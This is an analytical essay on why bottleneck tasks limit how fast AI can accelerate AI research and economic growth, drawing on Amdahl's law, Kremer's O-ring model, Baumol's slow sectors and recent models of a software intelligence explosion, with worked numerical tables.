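Code also has to pass through slower stages before it is useful. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once engineers were producing more code, and that its staff now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's supply of compute had also grown, so better agents don't account for the whole increase.

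### When the shares change

Amdahl's law holds f, the share of the work that is sped up, fixed, but in AI research f is rising. If AI makes its tasks ten times as fast, increasing f from 60% to 90% raises the overall speedup from 2.2 to 5.3. A higher f also makes further gains in s more valuable. With f at 90%, increasing s from 10 to 100 raises the overall speedup from 5.3 to 9.2.

The share of work that AI completed almost alone at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in about five months. That share isn't the same as f, because AI also speeds up tasks that people still direct, but its rise is evidence that the automated part of research is growing. At OpenAI, agents now do much of the technical troubleshooting and more of the monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few people came. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*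 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded in November that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure, so estimates of f may go out of date before anyone can check them.

Labs can also reorganise the work around what is still slow. Writing about Amdahl's law in 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors often take on larger problems, in which the part that can't be divided is a smaller share of the total. A researcher who is waiting for one experiment can likewise direct agents on another, and OpenAI reports that more of its researchers are running four or more agents at once. Each project still takes as long as before, but the lab finishes more of them. The gain is smaller if the projects compete for the same chips, or if each needs the results of the one before.

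AI can directly ease some bottlenecks. Anthropic now has a model review every proposed change to its code. The company tested the tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The tasks that remain may be harder, though. OpenAI expects the least automatable ones to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues point out that no data show which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how strongly they will limit progress. Growth models that include slow tasks therefore have to assume how fast automation reaches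 them.

### Growth spurts from one component

Amdahl's law applies to algorithms as well as to the people and agents who improve them. Reinforcement learning, for example, spends compute both on generating a model's attempts and on updating the model afterwards. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of two such necessary processes, their compute costs add up, and Cunningham and colleagues write the efficiency of the whole as

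1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose both components start at 2, so that A = 1, and both double every year. A then doubles every year too. Now suppose AI becomes good at improving the second component, which starts to double every three months, while the first still doubles every year.

| Year | A1 | A2 | A | Growth in A over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 3.6 | 3.6-fold |
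| 2 | 8 | 512 | 7.9 | 2.2-fold |
| 3 | 16 | 8,192 | 16.0 | 2.03-fold |

Someone who measured only the first year would see a sharp acceleration and might extrapolate it. By the third year, growth is almost back to its old rate, even though the second component is still improving 16-fold a year. A ends up about twice as large as it would have been without AI, which is a gain of one year of ordinary progress.

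The spurt fades because the elasticity of A with respect to A2 equals the second component's share of the compute. That share starts at 50%, but if A1 stays fixed, it falls to 9% after a tenfold improvement in A2 and to 1% after a hundredfold one. Better AI can speed up research on the second component, but this doesn't easily sustain growth, because the resulting improvements in A2 raise A by less and less. With A1 fixed, growth in A could keep accelerating indefinitely only if β for the second component were below −1, meaning that each discovery made later ones much easier. Otherwise, AI would have to start improving the first component too.

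A component can also have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a chip's calculations. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI that rewrites it.

They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in speeding up inference, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. That could make spurts common, because AI could produce one for each component it learned to improve rapidly while architectures advanced at their old pace. Architectures have been the largest source of past progress, with the change from the LSTM to the Transformer accounting for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

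## O-ring production, where one weak step spoils the whole

Under Amdahl's law, a slow step delays a project, but the work on the other steps keeps its value. Some weak steps also make the other work less valuable. If a research team picks a worthless question, for example, flawless code and careful writing won't make the paper useful.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of this kind of production. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because the launch temperature made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. If we leave out capital, the model is a product of the quality of every step:

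Y = q1 × q2 × … × qn

Y is output as a share of what the process would yield if all n steps went perfectly. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the step perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product, or that the step always reduces the product's value by 5%. More workers can't make up for lower quality, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. The model therefore avoids Tadepalli's objection that, under the research law, enough weak researchers can match any strong one. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) reports that William Shockley had already used a similar multiplicative model in 1957 to explain the productivity of researchers.

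### Why both sides can use the model

| Quality of ten steps | Output under the product | Output under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Nine at 0.95, one at 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Nine perfect, one at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A small improvement in step i raises output by the size of the improvement times the product of all the other qualities. To see how that gain changes when some other step j gets better, differentiate again:

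∂²Y/∂qi∂qj = the product of the remaining n − 2 qualities

This cross-derivative is positive, so improving a step is worth more when the other steps are good. That is the case for compounding.

The case for bottlenecks comes from the same expression. If nine steps are at 0.99 and one is at 0.5, perfecting one of the nine adds 0.0046 to output. If the weak step were also at 0.99, the same improvement would add 0.0091. Kremer gives the example of an economy in which the quality of two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half. Output falls by 75%, and so does the value of improving any other task, so everyone else has less reason to invest in their skills.

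Under the minimum rule, improving any step except the worst adds nothing. Under the product rule, a 1% improvement in any step adds 1% to output, so σ is 1. The bottleneck arises because quality can't exceed 1, so perfecting a step at 0.99 raises output by only about 1%, while perfecting a step at 0.5 doubles it. The product is never higher than the minimum, and with many slightly flawed steps it is far lower, as the first row shows.

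### What people do with the freed time

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When some of the tasks are automated, the worker spends the saved time on the remaining ones and does them better, whereas under Amdahl's law the worker would finish sooner. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

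*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* models the quality of a manual task as proportional to the time the worker spends on it, and assumes that a machine does a task at a fixed quality for a fixed rent. Suppose a worker has ten tasks and ten hours, and one hour's work on a task gives a quality of 1. Quality has no upper limit in this version of the model. The table assumes that a machine also achieves a quality of 1 and rents for 3 units of output per task.

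| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 17 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 39.1 | 21.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | −17 |

Automating one task loses money but automating six makes a large profit, so the firm adopts several machines at once, which can happen even if the machines improve gradually. At this rent, the firm automates nothing until machine quality reaches about 0.87, and then it automates five tasks at once.

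The gains in the table are too large to take literally. If quality is a probability of success and the worker already achieves 0.95 on each task, unlimited extra attention to five tasks would raise output by at most 29%. Researchers choosing what to study probably have more room to improve than that. If OpenAI's researchers spend more of their time on the least automatable tasks, as the company expects, Gans and Goldfarb's model implies that some of that time would improve their decisions.

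In this model, adding up exposure scores, which rate how well AI can do each task in a job, can mislead because no fixed value per task would give both the loss from automating one task and the profit from automating six. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, such scores overstate how many workers AI will displace. Averaging the ratings on Epoch AI's list of research tasks has the same problem, because two companies with the same average could have very different weak steps.

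Once nine of the ten tasks are automated, the worker does the last one at a quality of 10, so giving it to a machine of quality 1 would cut output by 90%. But automating it would also save the worker's whole salary. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that firms therefore have most reason to invest in automating a task when few others remain.

### One check for several steps

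AI often does a task badly, so someone must check the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it, check the output, and repeat until it is right. AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, with a person checking only the final result. The chain's probability of success is the product of its steps' probabilities of success, but each attempt needs only one check.

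Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Cheapest alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand: 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand: 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI: 4.4 |

The steps take 35.4 units of a person's time when done separately. A chain of all three succeeds in only 25.7% of attempts (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), but each attempt takes 4 units to check, so the expected time is 4/0.257, or 15.6 units. The arrangement that takes the least time gives AI a step that it fails 70% of the time, because stopping for a person to do that step would add more time than the extra failures do.

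The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the two that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both and total time falls from 28 units to about 24.

These savings depend on attempts that take little time and compute, and on a final check that catches errors from any step. The three-step chain needs almost four attempts on average, and the model doesn't count the time or compute they use. A lab short of inference compute would have to count it, and could hardly repeat a three-month training run four times.

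Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions against records of which work tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude:

- AI-executed tasks should sit next to each other. Runs of them averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in any typical random reordering but still short.
- A task should be more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do. An AI-executed immediate neighbour raised the probability by 4 to 6 percentage points after controls for the type of occupation or task, and tasks two places away had no clear effect.
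- Jobs in which the suitable tasks are scattered should use less AI. This held in 525 business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, but there was no detectable effect across 872 occupations.

The occupational analysis uses a task order guessed by a language model, which may explain why it didn't detect an effect. AI may also perform both of two neighbouring tasks because they are similar in ways the controls missed. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that automating one step causes firms to automate the next.

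### Long tasks and small error rates

An AI agent on a long task resembles a chain without checks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The chance of success then halves over a fixed length, like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

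chance of success = 0.5^(t/H)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at 92% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and a quarter of sixteen-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent can reach 80% success only on tasks up to about a third of H, and 99% only on tasks up to about a seventieth of H.

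Small improvements in reliability therefore have large effects. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If the rate falls to 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing about 690.

Error correction can produce the same gain without reducing the number of mistakes the agent makes. If the agent errs in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected mistake. The two improvements multiply, so halving the errors and halving the share left uncorrected makes the horizon four times as long. A better model might make fewer errors, and a scaffold that tests the work might catch more of them. The gains don't multiply if the errors the better model still makes are also the hardest to notice.

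METR's early data roughly fitted Ord's proposal, which Ord took as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. People may have been better at repairing errors, or the data may have mixed people of different ability.

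A constant failure rate fit the AI data imperfectly. It predicts that 80% horizons will be about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were four to six times shorter. Ord later dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. On the revised view, agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant rate predicts.

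But a falling failure rate across tasks doesn't mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work on a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 2 hours and the other half have a half-life of 32 hours. The agent completes 45% of eight-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict 20% at sixteen hours. It instead completes 36%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind of task, even though the failure rate within each task never changes. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual time-horizon curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

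Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an agent is as likely to succeed four times at a one-hour task as once at a similar four-hour task. The task length at which it has an even chance of four successes in a row should then be shorter than its ordinary horizon by a factor of four. An analysis that Zhao cites found a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. This could mean that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, or that human working time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI. Zhao thinks telling these explanations apart requires experiments with the same task at several lengths.

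In the same data, every run succeeded or every run failed in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Some of this agreement may come from faults shared by runs launched together. But the agreement suggests that agents often fail because they can't do a particular step, not because small random slips build up. In that case, more attempts would help little, while teaching the model the missing skill could help a great deal.

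### Fixing the last weak step

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and developers raise the steps to 99% one at a time. The chance of completing the task starts at 0.1%. It is 3% after five fixes, 23% after eight and 46% after nine. The tenth fix takes it to 90%, adding about as much as the first nine together. Every fix nearly doubles the success rate, so progress looks steady on a logarithmic scale, but a user who needs the task done reliably sees a long period of failure followed by sudden success.

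Demirer and colleagues find similar jumps in the human time needed. In their two-step example, general improvements in AI raise its chance of success on the easier step from 50% to about 92%. AI takes over that step, and the human time needed falls from 14 units to about 10. It then becomes worth chaining both steps, and the remaining rise to 100% cuts the time from about 10 units to 4.

In practice, people usually take over a weak step before it ruins the product. Quality then stays high, but the person's time limits the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. If AI already does 90% of a project a hundred times as fast, learning to do the last 10% equally fast and well raises the overall speedup from 9.2 to 100. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had strong engineering skills but poor research judgement, so better judgement might bring this kind of gain. It would have to be good enough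 that people didn't need to correct it, and other weak steps could then appear.

A jump in one project need not produce a jump in the whole field. Projects have different weak steps and AI will fix them at different times, so progress across the field is smoother. Demirer and colleagues show that many firms, each using inputs in fixed proportions, can together behave like a single CES formula, though they assume σ is below 1 rather than estimating it. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also finds that the content of jobs mostly changes smoothly, except when the number of jobs changes or standard interfaces make work easier to divide. Frontier AI research would progress less smoothly if the same missing skill, such as judgement, held back most projects.

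The gain from fixing weak steps in any one process is also limited. Once all ten steps are at 0.99, perfecting them all would add only about 10%. But better quality makes more complicated processes worthwhile, and in Kremer's model firms with higher-skilled workers choose products with more steps. A lab with reliable agents could likewise attempt longer research projects, where small flaws matter again. At 0.99 per step, a ten-step project succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred-step project only 37%.

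## Baumol's slow tasks and the race between automation and bottlenecks

Amdahl's law and the O-ring model describe a single project. In 1967 the economist William Baumol asked what happens to a whole economy when some kinds of work become more productive every year and others barely change. One of his examples was a half-hour piece for horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, however productive factories become.

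Baumol's model has a stagnant sector, such as music, and a progressive sector, such as manufacturing, in which output per worker keeps growing. Wages have to rise in both, because otherwise musicians would leave for factory jobs. Concerts therefore get steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying both in the same proportions, the stagnant sector absorbs a growing share of the workforce and total spending, and the economy's growth slows toward the stagnant sector's rate.

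Suppose two industries each start with half the workforce, people always buy equal amounts of their products, and output per worker grows 20% a year in one and 1% in the other.

| Year | Slow industry's share of workers and spending | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 9.7% |
| 10 | 85% | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.4 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 99.4% | 2.7 | 1.1% |

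By year 30, workers in the fast industry are 237 times as productive as at the start, but their industry contributes almost nothing to growth. Buying equal amounts corresponds to σ = 0. At any σ below 1, the slow industry still ends up with nearly all the spending, though this takes longer. Above 1, buyers switch to whatever is getting cheaper, and the fast industry ends up with nearly all the spending instead.

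Computing looks like a case of σ below 1. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers got cheaper throughout, so falling prices alone can't explain the earlier rise. Firms were also giving computers new work, which Baumol's model leaves out.

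### Tasks that pass to machines

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model output as requiring a range of tasks that are complements. Machines do a share f of the tasks, people do the rest, and f rises over time.

Tadepalli uses the same structure for AI research. L is the number of human researchers. X is the amount of AI labour, measured so that one unit does as much as one researcher on any task that AI can do. As long as AI labour is plentiful enough for people to stick to the tasks that AI can't do, research effort is

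R = [f^(1−ρ)·X^ρ + (1−f)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the CES formula with weights that shift as f rises. A higher f spreads AI labour over more tasks, leaving less for each, and concentrates people on fewer tasks. When AI labour is abundant, human work is the scarce input, so the gain from concentrating people outweighs the loss from spreading AI labour.

If f stays fixed and AI labour becomes unlimited, the first term in the bracket disappears and research effort reaches a ceiling of

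L·(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| Share of tasks that AI can do (f) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

The column for σ = 0 is Amdahl's ceiling, 1/(1 − f). At higher values of σ, the ceiling rises much faster than this formula because more work on one task can partly make up for scarce work on another.

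Suppose machines take over a small fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. The ceiling then grows by θ/(1−σ) a year, or 2.9% if θ is 2% and σ is 0.3. Aghion and co-authors showed that a whole economy can grow steadily in this way. Machines become more plentiful, which by Baumol's logic shrinks their share of income, but they also take on new tasks, which restores it. Growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

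Benjamin Jones later applied Baumol's argument to research itself. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises him as arguing that hard-to-improve steps in the research process limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas. How tight that limit is depends on θ/(1−σ), and most of the disagreement is about θ.

### What automation has done for growth since 1950

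Jones and Tonetti tried to measure θ for the United States. They had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do by hand. The tool then judged which of these tasks machines had taken over by each decade. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

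In their model, automating a task doesn't immediately raise productivity. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't change costs. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while the worker would have improved little. With σ = 0.3, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

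They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but no new tasks had been automated after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (growth in output that more capital and labour can't explain) would have disappeared. In line with Baumol's result, machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42%.

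The 87% estimate is uncertain. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. Their March draft also relies heavily on a language model's count of tasks, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half the measured one, the lower bound on the machines' lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results also depend on the choice of σ. At σ = 0.1 the lost growth is at least 57%, and at σ = 0.5 it is at least 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

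In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs that computers were about to set off explosive growth. He reasoned that if they were, buyers would already be shifting their spending toward the products of fast-improving industries, productivity growth would be speeding up, and capital would be taking a rising share of income. Most of the tests came out negative. Capital's share was rising, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near.

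In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, while the share going to computers fell. These data provide little evidence about AI agents, which were barely in use by 2023.

### How slowly growth accelerates

Jones and Tonetti begin their forecasts with a thought experiment. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by about 1% if AI supplied unlimited amounts of everything software now does, which accounts for about 2% of GDP. Output would rise by less than a fifth if AI supplied unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP.

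That second figure is probably too low, because the calculation holds the inputs to all other tasks fixed. If everyone whose work AI had taken over moved to the remaining tasks and was equally productive there, the same formula would give a gain of about 80%. Many of them would be less productive in a new job, at least at first, so the actual gain may lie between the two figures.

In the full simulations, new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and this applies to research as well as to ordinary production. Jones and Tonetti run two versions:

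- If automation follows the pattern of American business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be on the old trend.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

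The numbers have changed between versions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the slides for a talk in May, growth in the faster scenario reaches 13%. A later draft sets σ at 0.2 and has growth reach that level by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

A rough formula explains why the two runs differ so much. Growth eventually becomes explosive if the rate at which people improve plus θ/(1−σ) exceeds the economy's current growth rate. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year and that the economy grows by 3%. With θ at 1.7%, the sum is about 3%, right at the threshold. With θ at 4%, the rate in the computer industry, it is about 6%. Even then the explosion takes about 40 years, because machines must first take over nearly all the remaining tasks.

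Tasks that machines can never do matter little at first. Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which people keep 3% of tasks forever with one in which machines eventually do everything. In the simulation that follows the historical pattern, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but not the historical value of θ, because the data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many kinds of task had much economic effect. The blog expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It bases these forecasts on rising time horizons and assumes the trend extends to physical work, which tests of software tasks can't establish.

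AI research is easier to automate quickly than the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten class and caring for a confused patient at night, neither of which is needed to train a model. The part of Anthropic's research and development work that needed more than high-level supervision shrank by about a quarter between March and August 2026, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's data the human share of tasks fell by 1.7% in a year. But research also has slow tasks. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The AI agents that failed at open-ended research projects were weakest at decisions like these.

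### How fast automation has to be

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, conclude that slow tasks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Their condition follows from the formula for research effort. Inside the bracket, the human term grows relative to the AI term whenever

((1−f)/f) × (X/L)^(1−σ)

grows, and human tasks then come to limit the total. To prevent this, the ratio of human tasks to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, has to fall at least (1−σ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour.

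Suppose σ is 0.5, AI can do half of all research tasks, and a lab starts with equal amounts of AI and human labour. Suppose also that AI labour grows tenfold a year while the number of people stays fixed. The ratio of human to automated tasks must then fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, each year. The last three columns show research effort as a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

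| Year | AI labour per unit of human labour | Required f | Effort if f keeps up | Effort if f stops at 95% | Effort if f stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 76% | 8.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 91% | 61 | 61 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 97% | 532 | 294 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99% | 5,100 | 386 | 4.0 |

When f rises fast enough, research effort grows almost as fast as AI labour, even though people still do some essential tasks at every stage. If f instead stays at 50%, a ten-thousandfold increase in AI labour only doubles research effort. A lower σ requires faster automation. At σ = 0.3, for example, f would have to reach 83% after one year instead of 76%.

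If AI can never do some of the tasks, the condition must eventually fail, because the ratio of human to automated tasks can't keep falling. In the table, a limit of 95% starts to matter in the third year. By then research effort has already risen about thirtyfold, and it keeps rising toward a ceiling of 400. So even if some tasks always need humans, a very large acceleration is still possible before the ceiling limits it.

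Even if the condition is met, an explosion requires AI progress to feed back into further progress strongly enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

AI labour and the automated share of tasks both depend on how good AI is. Tadepalli links them in one model, with fixed numbers of researchers and chips, and asks when AI progress would keep accelerating. The model separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is f, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful research work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, because the model treats one excellent answer as equal to several adequate ones.

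A lab needs both researchers and chips. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to supply the labour of 9,000 more. If AI can do half of the tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the lab's research effort is equivalent to that of 3,600 researchers who can do every task.

If efficiency rises tenfold and f doesn't change, effort rises only to about 3,960, because the half of the work done by humans limits it. If f instead rises to 99% at the old efficiency, effort rises to 10,000. It can't go higher, because people and chips together supply only 10,000 researchers' worth of labour, however many tasks AI can attempt. With both improvements, effort reaches 91,000.

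Cheaper AI labour therefore has the same effect as adding researchers, while greater capability increases the share of the work they can do. Without efficiency gains, the number of researchers stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find. Capability gains are also needed, because otherwise the extra AI researchers can only work on tasks that already have plenty of labour.

To turn this into conditions, let A measure how efficiently models run, so that AI labour grows in proportion to A. Suppose also that the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ percent whenever A rises by one percent. With λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, as in the research law, the two returns are

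rE = λ/β

rC = (λ/β) × μ/(1−σ)

The efficiency return, rE, is the familiar r measured for inference. The capability return, rC, is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1, and in the long run the lower one determines how fast it builds.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' condition for automation to outrun the bottleneck is that μ exceeds 1−σ, in which case the capability return is higher than the efficiency return. If the condition holds, Baumol's slow tasks are no longer the main obstacle, but progress can still slow because ideas get harder to find.

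### From time horizons to a share of research

Efficiency is the simpler return to estimate. Tadepalli uses logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff, equivalent to 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives rE = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks that would show how f has grown. Anthropic has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI automates each, but has published only aggregate results. Tadepalli therefore derives capability growth from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the time horizon.

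To estimate how much work lies in long tasks, Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of AI's time horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work, leaving 2^(−1.31), or about 40%. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that only 46% of that growth comes from software and that the rest depends on more training compute, which the model holds fixed.

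Multiplying the three numbers gives the rate at which better software shrinks the human-only share of research. Dividing by 1−σ, with σ at 0.61, converts it into the growth rate of the ceiling, and dividing by the growth in staff gives the return:

rC = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86)

With unrounded inputs this comes to 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold. Doubling the ceiling would be enough to sustain the next round.

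This estimate is based on little data about the longest tasks, which matter most. The fit uses 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects last weeks or months, and the last tasks left to humans are likely to be among the longest. Fitting the distribution above one hour instead of four lowers the exponent to 0.52, which would reduce rC to about 1.4.

A task's length may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. An agent can run hundreds of experiments over several days and still choose the wrong hypothesis, a decision that takes a minute. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of the judgement needed for such a choice.

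Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. If the part of its work that still needs closer human involvement kept shrinking at its pace from March to August 2026, it would fall by about half in a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a fall of 92% a year when training compute is also growing. Putting Anthropic's slower rate into the formula and leaving the rest unchanged lowers rC from its baseline of 3.45 to slightly below 1. Five months is a short period, and Anthropic's rate probably understates the growth in capability because a company may take time to hand over work that AI can already do. Even so, the capability condition looks less secure than it does at the baseline.

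### Why the result is on a knife-edge

Tadepalli also ran a simulation that drew all six inputs at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. The table shows the results of 200,000 draws.

| | Capability return above 1 | Capability return below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return above 1 | 49% | 7% |
| Efficiency return below 1 | 37% | 7% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli doesn't present this as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the ranges rest partly on judgement and the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return, so the evidence is compatible with both conditions failing.

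Efficiency is the lower return in 80% of draws. In those draws automation outpaces the bottleneck, and if progress stops accelerating, the first cause is the cost of AI labour falling too slowly. This is the more robust finding, though it would weaken if time horizons overstate how quickly AI takes over research.

The growth rate of efficiency accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a rate of 1.17, which comes from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with models that anyone can download. The other half is split evenly among three rates:

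- 0.99 for language-model pretraining;
- 0.92 for image recognition;
- 0.09 for the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale.

The inference estimate alone would give an efficiency return of 1.36, while the scale-independent estimate alone would give 0.10. If most algorithmic progress needs growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, a lab with fixed chips might be much closer to the lower figure. However, their experiments measured the efficiency of training AI systems, while the model uses the efficiency of running them.

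The denominator is also questionable. Research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, but labs also used more chips for experiments. Tadepalli cites a combined measure of research inputs that grew at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, which would reduce the efficiency return to 0.80. The periods don't match either, because the staff data start in late 2022 and the inference data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

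Even if 1.07 is right, crossing the threshold doesn't imply a sudden explosion. Once AI does most of the research, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 4% less time than the one before, assuming no duplication of effort (λ = 1). A thousandfold gain in efficiency would raise the growth rate by a little over 50%. The initial influx of AI researchers could speed up progress far more.

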